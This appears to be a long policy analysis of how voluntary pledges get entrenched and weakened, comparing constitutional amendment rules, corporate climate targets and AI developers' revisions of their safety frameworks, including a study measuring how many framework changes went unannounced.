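Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs argue in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015) that formal rules are only one way to make a policy last. Politicians can also entrench a policy *functionally*, by changing who has the power and the motive to reverse it. Congress could abolish American public pensions by an ordinary majority, for example, but workers pay contributions throughout their careers and would punish anyone who tried. A law that weakens trade unions can last because it reduces the money and organisation available to the party that would repeal it.

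Levinson and Sachs point out that lawyers are suspicious when one legislature formally binds the next, but often accept functional entrenchment that has the same effect. They treat such entrenchment as a general feature of politics that can protect both good and bad policies.

Fidesz used institutions as well as laws for this purpose. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* (Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele) describes officials who could veto future governments' actions. A Budget Council could block the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had no budget by the end of March. These arrangements could have crippled a government with 60 per cent of the seats. They failed in 2026 because Tisza had enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

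An AI company could entrench a safety pledge functionally by signing customer contracts that require outside testing before each release. The company would then have to renegotiate every contract to drop the tests, whatever the pledge's amendment clause allowed. The company could also build the tests into its release software and hire a large team to run them, whose members would then have a reason to defend the pledge.

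Changes that weaken a pledge can become entrenched in the same way. If a company drops a safeguard and releases a profitable model, it soon has customers, staff and investors who depend on that model, and restoring the safeguard becomes harder than keeping it would have been. A company can therefore reverse a change more easily if it mistakenly strengthened its pledge than if it mistakenly weakened it, which is a reason to require more notice before weakening a pledge.

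### Should the past rule the present?

Thomas Jefferson made the classic case against entrenchment in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that a generation lasts about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution and law expire after that time. This happens to match the average lifespan of constitutions that Elkins and colleagues found.

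Madison replied that regular expiry would create dangerous uncertainty as each deadline approached, and that people often benefit from what earlier generations arranged. He also argued that people consent to existing laws by leaving them in place. This last argument works only if people can realistically change those laws, so stronger entrenchment weakens it.

Another reply is that some entrenched rules protect the ability of the living to choose. A rule requiring elections every three years keeps power with later voters, whereas an entrenched tax rate takes a decision away from them. *Revised Hungarian Constitution*, a resolution on Hungary published by Greens/EFA, objected to cardinal laws for this reason, warning that they would give future elections "less significance".

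In November 2022, New Zealand's parliament voted to require a 60 per cent majority for any future privatisation of water services. Constitutional lawyers objected to using such a rule in an ordinary policy dispute, and the government removed the clause within weeks.

The most recent example is Sweden's decision to make its constitution harder to amend. According to the Riksdag's *Stärkt skydd för demokratin och domstolarnas oberoende (vilande grundlagsförslag)* (2026), an amendment will need at least half of all members in the first vote and two-thirds in the second from 1 April 2027. The reform aims to protect democracy and the courts, and followed a period in which democracy weakened elsewhere in Europe. The Conservative, a political website, objected that a minority of members could veto every change.

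According to Ruotsi, the Sweden Democrats, then the second-largest party, argued that the higher threshold should cover only the most central provisions, because a blanket rule could delay urgent reforms. Several of the organisations and experts consulted also wanted separate tiers. The government answered that it is extremely difficult to identify which provisions deserve more protection. An AI company that wants to entrench only its core commitments will have the same difficulty, and will need to name those commitments in advance so that nobody has to classify them during a dispute.

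Sweden's reform avoided a common unfairness by meeting the two-thirds threshold it introduced. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the final vote on 4 November 2026 was 284 to 61. That means 81 per cent of the 349 members voted in favour. The New South Wales government, by contrast, imposed a referendum requirement on its successors without holding a referendum itself. A company could follow Sweden's example by getting its outside reviewer's approval for the amendment clause before adopting it.

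For companies, the objection to being bound by past rules is mostly that the people who write a safety pledge usually know less about AI than those who will apply it two years later. Jefferson's remedy of automatic expiry would let a company escape its pledge by doing nothing. A fixed review date is safer, provided the old text stays in force until the company properly adopts a new one.

### When the board is author, voter and judge

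In a constitutional democracy, different people usually write the rules, vote on changes and decide disputes. In most AI companies, the board or the executives it appoints can do all three for a voluntary pledge. Copying a constitutional safeguard into a pledge will achieve little without independent people to make it work.

| Device | What makes it work in a state | Nearest equivalent for a company |
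|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Rival parties hold some of the necessary votes | The necessary votes include directors whom the chief executive and main owners cannot remove |
| Two votes with an election between | Voters can change who casts the second vote | Some directors change between the votes, and people outside management choose the new ones |
| Referendum | The people affected have a vote | Staff vote on any weakening |
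| Unamendable clause | A court enforces it | An outside body can enforce it |
| Court review | The government cannot easily replace the judges | A reviewer serves a fixed term and the company cannot dismiss or outnumber it |

Suppose a board of nine directors needs six votes to weaken its pledge. If the chief executive chooses all nine, this requirement will rarely matter. A rule that requires only a simple majority, plus the consent of one independent reviewer, may be stricter.

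Self-entrenchment has a similar limit. Section 7A held in New South Wales because of a statute that the local parliament couldn't repeal. A pledge on a company's website has no such support unless the company also puts it somewhere enforceable, such as its charter. Otherwise, it resembles New Zealand's section 268, which depends on custom. It may be even weaker, because New Zealand's parties restrain each other, while a company has no opposition party that could take over.

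Self-entrenching wording is worth including even in an unenforceable pledge. If a company cuts its notice period and weakens a safeguard in the same week, the wording lets staff, customers and journalists identify the breach by comparing two dates.

The clause also has to cover indirect ways of weakening the pledge. Fidesz changed the court's membership, its powers and finally the whole constitution. A company could likewise replace its reviewer, redefine "frontier model" so that the pledge no longer applies to its products, or withdraw the framework and publish another under a new name. Each of these should count as an amendment if it weakens a protected commitment, and the reviewer should decide whether it does.

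## Corporate climate targets: what happened when companies revised them

Thousands of companies have publicly promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set date. Each company chooses its own target, can revise it, and usually reports on its own progress, much as AI developers do with safety pledges. The deadlines for many climate targets have passed, so researchers can check what happened to them.

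### How a target can shrink and keep its headline number

Companies sort their emissions into three *scopes*. Scope 1 covers what they burn, scope 2 covers the electricity they buy, and scope 3 covers everything else connected with the business, such as emissions from suppliers. A target needs to state which scopes it covers, the percentage cut, the base year the cut is measured from and the end date. As *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (2025) explains, a target can limit either total emissions or emissions *intensity*, such as tonnes per unit of output. A company can change any of these parts separately.

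Suppose a company emitted 1 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, 300,000 from its own operations and 700,000 from its suppliers, and promised to cut the total by 40 per cent by 2030.

| Revision | Emissions in 2030 if the company exactly meets the target |
|---|---|
| None | 600,000 tonnes |
| Move the end date to 2035 | 725,000, if it cuts the same amount every year |
| Use 2022 as the base year, when it emitted 1.2 million | 720,000 |
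| Leave out the suppliers | 880,000, if their emissions stay the same |
| Cut intensity by 40 per cent instead, while output grows by half | 900,000 |
| Stop mentioning the target | No limit |

After every revision except the last, the company can still advertise a 40 per cent cut.

*Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) collects examples of revised climate targets from the Net Zero Tracker, a database of climate commitments. UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 and reported this on page 44 of its sustainability report. Wells Fargo disclosed in a drop-down section of a web page that it had abandoned its scope 3 targets. HSBC wrote that it had "revisited" a target when it moved its net-zero date from 2030 to 2050. Each bank disclosed its change, but few readers would have found the disclosures. Tatlow recommends keeping old targets online and giving a revision as much publicity as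 the original announcement.

A safety pledge can also have a moving baseline. If a developer promises that its models will not add much risk beyond what existing technology allows, each dangerous model a rival releases raises the risk the pledge permits, without any change to its text.

### What became of the targets for 2020

The most direct evidence on abandoned targets comes from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025). The paper used company reports to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, to find 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020.

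| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

The published abstract gives the share that missed as 9 per cent, but 88 out of 1,041 is 8.5 per cent. A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it or postponed it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, which had promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17 per cent between 2013 and 2020. In 2020 its financial statements omitted that target and included new ones for 2025 and 2045.

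The researchers could estimate the outcome for 117 of the companies whose targets had disappeared, because these targets limited total emissions. About 63 per cent of them would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320 such companies, more than a quarter of the 1,041 companies failed, compared with the one in twelve that the reported outcomes suggest. This is only a rough guess, since intensity targets are often easier to meet. Over a third of the 117 would have met the target they dropped, so a disappearance isn't proof of failure.

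Few companies that missed their targets drew attention to it. Lu, Kim and Jiang found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that fell short, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, their own summary of an earlier version of the paper. Only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 companies issued a press release about it. News outlets covered three of the failures, all at companies that had admitted them, and none of the targets that disappeared.

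The researchers found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders after a company missed its target. However, companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced these targets. Companies therefore benefited when they announced a target and faced little penalty if they later missed it, which is the timing problem that Kydland and Prescott described.

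Two companies that admitted missing their climate targets may have done worse than companies that kept quiet. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets* reports that after headlines about missed targets at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, both companies' shares fell relative to the market and shareholders filed environmental proposals. (The article mistakenly swaps the numbers of companies that met and missed their targets.) Two cases are weak evidence, but they would give a company that knew of them a reason to stay silent. Requiring every company to publish the outcome of each old target would reduce the advantage of staying silent.

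The share-price result is weak evidence because it rests on only about 90 companies. In a later working paper, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used news headlines to find 2,417 announcements of new targets between 2006 and 2023. In the days around an announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.235 per cent relative to what market movements would predict. The fall was larger for companies that had long published emissions data or had outside auditors check it. Companies whose shares fell further went on to cut their emissions intensity more.

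Investors seem able to tell which pledges a company is likely to keep, and they expect those pledges to cost money. Among companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to environmental or social goals made significant cuts in emissions. Companies chose these pay schemes themselves, so those that adopted them may already have been serious about cutting emissions. Still, an AI developer could make its pledge more believable by tying executives' pay to keeping it.

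### An outside approver for climate targets

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity that checks companies' climate targets. Five organisations, including CDP and the World Wide Fund for Nature, helped develop it. By August 2026, more than 11,600 companies had SBTi-validated targets, according to SBTi's *Ten things companies need to know about the updated Mandatory Five-Year Review* (2026).

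SBTi (2026) published new rules in June, which set out the following process.

1. The company's board approves a target and submits it.
2. A validation body that SBTi recognises checks the target against the standard.
3. The company publishes the target and lets SBTi display it on a public dashboard.
4. At the end of a five-year cycle, a validation body assesses the company's progress.

The rules also require a company to recalculate its base-year emissions, and publish the reason, if a merger, a sale or a correction changes them by 5 per cent or more in any scope. Suppose a company has promised to cut 300,000 tonnes of scope 1 emissions by 40 per cent, and then sells a factory that emitted 60,000. Without recalculation, the sale would deliver half of the promised 120,000-tonne cut, although the factory would still be polluting under its new owner. Recalculating lowers the base to 240,000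 tonnes and the emissions allowed under the target from 180,000 to 144,000. If the target no longer meets the standard after such a change, the company must revise it, submit it for validation again and explain the revision publicly.

This kind of rule distinguishes accounting changes from changes that weaken a target before any dispute starts. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for its tests. Whenever it replaced a test, it would run the old and new tests on the same model and publish the results, so that outsiders could see whether the new pass mark was easier to meet.

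SBTi's approval role gives it limited power over companies. Neither it nor the validation bodies independently verify emissions data, although large companies must hire a third party to do so. A company can also abandon a target without SBTi's consent. It then loses its place on a list, which matters only if customers or investors check it.

Companies could join the Science Based Targets initiative's (SBTi) list by promising to submit a net-zero target within 24 months. BNN Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies* reports that 239 of 590 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, missed the deadline, and SBTi marked their commitments as removed in March 2024. The public label was a reform, because until early 2023 SBTi had deleted expired commitments without any announcement.

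The 239 companies had failed to submit a plan, which is different from failing to cut emissions. Microsoft replied in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024) that its goals had not changed and that it still had a validated near-term target. The consultancy BSR's *1.5°C Targets* lists some innocent explanations, such as staff turnover and SBTi finishing its net-zero guidance only after many companies had signed up. But Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 had since had a net-zero target validated.

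### When the approver changes its own rules

Critics have questioned SBTi's independence from the companies it checks. Those companies pay SBTi's wholly owned subsidiary to validate their targets, so SBTi earns money from companies whose targets it might reject. In 2024, SBTi announced plans to separate standard-setting from validation.

That April, SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use carbon credits, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, towards their scope 3 targets. Staff protested that the trustees had bypassed SBTi's procedure for changing its standard, and called for the chief executive to resign. Within days, SBTi said the standard had not changed and any change would go through the normal procedure. The chief executive left that summer, citing personal reasons.

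SBTi then spent two years rewriting the standard, following the prescribed procedure. It convened expert groups, consulted the public on two drafts and published a list of the main changes. The final version, released on 11 June 2026, takes effect on 1 February 2027, giving companies nearly eight months' notice.

The new standard is looser in some ways and stricter in others. Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published* notes that the standard no longer requires targets to fit a limit of 1.5°C of warming, and Hans and Mooldijk's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) notes that a net-zero target is now optional. But companies must now publish or maintain a plan for reaching their targets, and a validation body will check whether they made progress. Carbon credits still do not count towards a target.

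Hans and Mooldijk worry that companies can choose among so many methods that SBTi's approval will no longer distinguish ambitious targets from minimal ones. Under the old standard, SBTi validated targets from both H&M and the ultra-fast-fashion company Shein, though Hans and Mooldijk consider the targets very different in quality. Companies may also use the old standard until the end of 2027, so until then they can choose whichever version suits them.

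If an AI developer's pledge relies on an outside standard, the pledge can weaken when someone else amends that standard. The developer could avoid this by naming the version it follows and treating a move to a looser version as an amendment to the pledge.

### Asking the shareholders

In August 2020 BP promised to produce 40 per cent less oil and gas in 2030 than in 2019. Almost no other large oil company had promised to shrink its main business. BP later put its climate plan to an advisory vote, but it held no vote when it weakened the plan.

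| Date | BP's plan for oil and gas output in 2030 | Shareholder vote |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 40% below 2019 | 88.5% approved the wider climate plan in May 2022 |
| February 2023 | 25% below 2019 | No vote on the change; 9.6% opposed the chair's re-election |
| February 2025 | No cut; output to grow to 2.3–2.5 million barrels a day | No vote on the change; 24.3% opposed the chair's re-election |

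Shareholders who objected to BP's revisions had to vote against the chair, Helge Lund, because BP gave them nothing more specific to vote on. In 2023 the vote against him was more than twice the usual 4 per cent, according to Morningstar's *BP's noisy AGM*, but Morningstar's analyst didn't expect it to alarm the board. In 2025 several large investors asked for a vote on the new strategy and BP refused. Net Zero Investor's *bp shareholders send clear message of disapproval to leadership* notes that BP had announced the strategy after the deadline for shareholders to submit their own proposals. The vote against Lund that year was the largest against a director of a FTSE 100 company in five years, according to Manifest's *Nearly a quarter of BP of investors vote against re-election of chair* (2025). But Lund had already said he would leave, so Herron (2025), in *bp Chairman Lund re-elected to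 board despite protest vote*, called it largely symbolic.

BP's timing matters for anyone drafting a notice period, because even months of notice won't help objectors if it begins just after their last chance to act. A clause could require the company to announce a weakening of its pledge before the deadline for shareholder proposals, or to call a special meeting.

A vote on the revision might not have saved BP's target, though. In March 2024 Shell loosened its goal for cutting carbon intensity by 2030 from 20 per cent to a range of 15 to 20 per cent, and dropped a goal of 45 per cent by 2035. It printed the old targets for comparison, although Tatlow found them in small print on page 49 of the report. Shell put the new strategy to a vote in May, and about 78 per cent of the votes cast supported it.

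Shareholders are an odd choice to protect a promise that costs the company money for the benefit of other people. If share prices tend to fall when a company announces a believable climate target, many investors will be glad if the company drops it. Some large pension funds care about climate damage to the rest of their portfolio, and might care about AI risks for the same reason, but at BP and Shell they were in the minority. A shareholder vote forces management to explain publicly why it is relaxing a target, but it is a weak form of outside approval because the voters' interests are too close to the company's.

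### A joint pledge that loosened and then collapsed

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, sponsored by the United Nations, began in April 2021 with 43 banks and grew to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians accused such alliances of breaking competition law and boycotting fossil fuels. Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules, so that a bank could aim for "well below" 2°C rather than 1.5°C. HSBC left anyway in July, and Barclays and UBS left in August. Barclays said the alliance no longer had enough members to be useful. On 3 October the alliance announced that it was closing, after its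 members voted that it should no longer be a membership organisation.

The looser rule didn't keep the banks in the alliance, probably because many were leaving for reasons that had little to do with 1.5°C. American politicians objected to the alliance itself, and each departure made membership less valuable to the remaining banks. Nobody can say whether the alliance would have lasted longer with its original rule. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals usually destroy international organisations, but a voluntary alliance of competing companies may be more fragile because it isn't based on a treaty and a member can leave by sending an email.

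Banks that kept their individual targets after October 2025 could revise them without having to meet a common minimum. An AI developer that relies on an industry body to approve its amendments faces the same risk. Its amendment clause should specify who takes over if that body closes and keep the existing text in force until someone does.

### Whether circumstances really changed

Companies that weaken a climate target usually say circumstances have changed. In 2023, BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, cited the energy shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. His successor, Murray Auchincloss, said in 2025 that BP had gone "too far, too fast" because it had expected a quicker move away from oil. Trellis' *It’s time we all come to grips with today’s emissions-reduction reality* (2026) describes a mismatch between what net-zero targets require of companies and what government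 policies support.

Companies cannot control everything their climate targets depend on. A company that planned to run on clean electricity, for example, cannot build the national grid by itself. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello 2026), a report from the business research group The Conference Board, therefore distinguishes three kinds of change. In a *technical recalibration*, the company updates its methods but keeps its ambition. In a *feasibility reset*, it changes the date, scope or level of the target because its assumptions have failed. In a *strategic retreat*, it lowers its ambition without a credible replacement. These labels are useful only if someone other than the company applies them, because any company would rather describe a strategic retreat as a feasibility reset.

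Companies give less flattering reasons in private than in public. The Conference Board asked sustainability executives what might lead their companies to adjust or delay a target. Fifty-five per cent chose capital, cost or return on investment, while 37 per cent chose the readiness of technology. Ordinary cost is a poor reason by the test of time inconsistency, because companies could have predicted it when they set the target.

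An observer can compare a company's reason for revising a target with what the company wrote down when it set the target. In its new rules, SBTi asks companies to describe the outside conditions their targets depend on, such as government policy or the supply of a new technology. SBTi also lets companies count some less direct climate measures when "structural constraints" stop them from acting more directly, but it does not accept "internal preferences, procurement choices, or cost considerations alone" as such constraints. An amendment clause in an AI safety pledge could include the same exclusion.

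It also matters whether the company caused the change itself. Tonello reports that Google's electricity demand rose by 37 per cent in 2025 as it built more AI data centres. Such growth may make a climate target much harder to meet, but the company chose to expand. Similarly, if an AI developer speeds up its releases and then finds that its safety tests take too long, it caused the emergency itself.

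Another check is whether a company restores its promise when conditions recover. An energy shortage is a fair reason for BP to produce more oil for a while, and nobody in 2020 had predicted the war behind it. But BP had just reported a record annual profit when it weakened its target in 2023. By February 2025 oil was much cheaper than it had been in 2022, and BP abandoned the target altogether. The first revision is therefore easier to defend as a response to events than the second, which looks more like a decision that oil was the better business. BP may have learned that returns on its green projects were poor, and it could have shown this by publishing its original forecasts next to the results.

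Changed circumstances evidently didn't force most companies to retreat from their climate targets. ESG Today's *84% of Companies Keeping or Accelerating Climate Targets* reports a 2025 study by the accounting firm PwC of 4,163 public companies, 84 per cent of which had kept or raised their targets. In the next edition the figure was 82 per cent, according to OneStop ESG's *PwC Finds 82% of Companies Hold or Accelerate Climate Targets*. However, keeping a target is easy until the company has to act on it. The Conference Board found that 58 per cent of the large American companies with scope 1 targets had flat or rising scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025, so many of the hardest decisions are still to come as 2030 approaches.

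### A legal duty to have a checked plan

Much of this evidence exists only if a company chooses to publish it, but in the European Union, Directive 2024/825 now makes some of it compulsory. Since 27 September 2026, a company that makes a claim to consumers about its future environmental performance, such as "climate neutral by 2040", has had to support it with clear, public commitments. These must be part of a detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and the resources to carry it out. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. If a claim doesn't meet these requirements and is likely to influence what people buy, national authorities can treat it as misleading.

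The directive regulates only how a company advertises its target. A company may still weaken its plan, and the directive sets no notice period and requires nobody's consent. But the regular checks should make it harder for a target to disappear as 320 did in 2020, because an expert's last published report would show what the company had promised and how much progress it had made. A company can avoid the duty by no longer making the claim to consumers, and some may prefer to say less about their plans. By early December the rules had applied for only ten weeks, too short to show whether companies will improve their plans or just stop advertising them.

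## What comparing versions of AI safety frameworks shows

Most AI developers published their first safety framework in 2024 or 2025, and seven of the twelve with a framework have already revised it. Researchers can therefore compare what a company first promised with what it promises now, as Jiang, Kim and Lu did for climate targets. The frameworks also contain the developers' own rules for revising them.

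### The amendment clauses developers have written

Most frameworks' amendment clauses are a few sentences long. The table shows the clauses of six large developers, as METR quoted them in December 2025. By July 2026, all of these developers except OpenAI had issued newer versions, so some of the wording may have changed.

| Developer and version | Who approves a change | Notice period | Publication | Reasons |
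|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 | The board, after consulting a separate oversight trust | None, but publication must come first | New text before the change takes effect, with a change log | Not required |
| OpenAI, 2 | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group | None | Not promised | Not required |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review it | None | Not promised | Not required |
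| Meta, 1.1 | Not stated | None | Not promised | Not required |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews it | None | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Not required |
| xAI, August 2025 | Not stated | None | xAI intends to publish updates | Not required |

None of these developers set a notice period, though Anthropic came closest by promising to publish a new version before it takes effect. None of their amendment clauses requires outside approval, makes it harder to weaken a commitment than to strengthen it, or covers changes to the clause itself.

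Magic, a smaller developer, has a specific rule for one kind of weakening. Its policy sets performance thresholds for its models, and Magic may raise them only with its board's approval and input from outside security and AI safety advisers. The advisers cannot block the change, but the rule shows that a single sentence can make a policy harder to weaken than to strengthen.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives its Safety Advisory Group little power over amendments. The group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so OpenAI's leadership can decline to reappoint a member who resists a change. Mihov and Sibert's monetary committee,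 by contrast, gets some of its independence from overlapping terms and public votes.

Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its amendment clause is fuller. The clause names the officers who may propose a change and requires OpenAI to present material changes to a board committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI must also publish a changelog with its justifications within 30 days of the update, so readers may not learn of a change until a month after it takes effect.

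OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI has therefore promised less explanation for changes to its voluntary commitments than for changes to those it makes to comply with the law.

### What developers promised in Seoul

All six companies had already jointly promised to explain changes. In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and agreed to publish safety frameworks. The text, as it appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), says the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future". If they do, the signatories must be open about the changes, "including their reasons, through public updates".

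This promise has no deadline, so a company could explain a change months later. Nobody has to approve the change or check the explanation, and the text contains no procedure for leaving the agreement.

The signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. Companies should take advice on these thresholds from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. A company can therefore raise a threshold, publish its reason, release the model and still claim to have kept its Seoul promise.

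### An escape clause tied to competitors

OpenAI added an escape clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, subject to three conditions.

1. OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
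2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

This clause is more precise than a general exception for emergencies, and the public acknowledgement would give critics something to examine. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable and how much its own adjustment increases the risk. OpenAI could also make the acknowledgement after the adjustment.

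The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is weak if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a model and the rival's stop 20 per cent. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 30 per cent and still meet the requirement. Only its own judgement about the overall risk would prevent it from doing so.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that other developers have also tied their commitments to what competitors do. Meta, for example, asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The standard set by such a pledge changes as competitors' actions change, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful developers when their competitors use weaker safeguards.

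Whether such conditions are reasonable depends partly on how much harm one more unsafe model would do. If anyone can already download a model that helps with an attack, a second one may add little risk. But five companies could each decide that the risk they add is too small to matter, and together add a lot. A condition like OpenAI's would not prevent this, because each company would assess only its own adjustment.

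### Measuring what a developer's account leaves out

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers would miss if they relied on developers' own accounts of their revisions. The study collected the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them. The pairs contained 710 commitments, including those that appeared only in the later version.

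1. List every commitment in the older version, from "must" to "may", and find its counterpart in the newer one. Then list any new commitments.
2. Decide whether each change is *material*. A material change affects a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result.
3. Record whether the developer strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document. A change that goes in both directions counts as a weakening.
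4. Read only the developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and decide whether a reader would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

The last step has three possible answers. One is that the developer *announced* the change, as Meta did when it wrote in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

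Microsoft *partially announced* a change to its amendment clause. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to at least every twelve months. Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog, so readers could tell that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

When OpenAI revised its safety framework, it dropped a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. The new version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in its account of the revision.

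The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form, depending on how it treats partial announcements:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its safety framework made 42 material changes, of which 30 weakened the framework, 2 strengthened it and 10 added new commitments. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partially announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is 57 per cent (24 of 42). The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 24 per cent (10 of 42).

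In its twelve-item changelog, OpenAI called its old way of testing safeguards "flawed" and explained what would replace it, which gave outsiders a reason they could assess. It also disclosed that it was giving less priority to safety drills. But the changelog left out a new footnote. Under that footnote, models adapted from one that had not crossed the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

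Some classifications are debatable. Zhu counts OpenAI's competitor clause as announced, citing a changelog item about an "approach for maintaining responsible safeguards". A stricter coder who went by that item alone might call the change partially announced, because readers couldn't tell from it that the safeguards could become weaker. That would raise OpenAI's strict rate to 25 out of 42, or 60 per cent.

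### What eight accounts revealed

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
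| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| **Total** | | **392** | **140** | **134** | **118** | **64%** | **30%** |

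On the strict reading, readers of these accounts could not have identified 252 of the 392 material changes; on the lenient reading, the number is 118. The other four revisions, all xAI's, have no rate because xAI published no account of them. That is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul to explain changes publicly.

Longer accounts did not reliably identify more of the changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is more than 14,000 words long and left two-thirds of the changes unidentified on the strict reading. Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 is 358 words long and has the lowest strict rate. Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's extensive reasoning for version 3.0 as evidence that developers can revise their frameworks more openly. That is fair, but a company can explain its main decision at length without listing every change.

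Lists did slightly better than narratives, with a strict rate of 61 per cent compared with 70. To check whether this could be chance, Zhu considered all 56 ways of labelling three of the eight accounts as narrative. About 13 per cent gave a gap at least as large as the real one, so the difference isn't convincing evidence that lists are better. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of that either.

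### Redlines and unmarked changes

The study assigns a silent revision rate of zero to any revision published with a redline, because a redline shows every edit. Only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0.

Zhu checked the zero result by tracing a small redlined revision of Anthropic's policy, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes. Readers with only Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of them on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

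However, a redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they weaken a commitment. Six of the fifteen marked passages in this one contained only editorial changes, such as a new date. Anthropic never said whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. A reader could probably work through fifteen passages, but a redline of a complete rewrite might be almost as hard to use as two separate documents.

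Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would meet this requirement, but a list and a redline together would be more useful. Readers could use the list to find the important changes and the redline to check that the list is complete.

Readers also need the old versions to check a changelog. Anthropic's separate legal-compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so only readers with saved copies can check it.

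Developers sometimes replace a framework file without giving it a new version number. In March 2025 Meta changed its framework but still called it version 1.1. The original covered models that would match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the framework no longer covered models that would only equal them. The silent revision rates leave out replacements like this because they are based only on comparisons between versions with different labels. An amendment clause should therefore require a new version number and date for every change.

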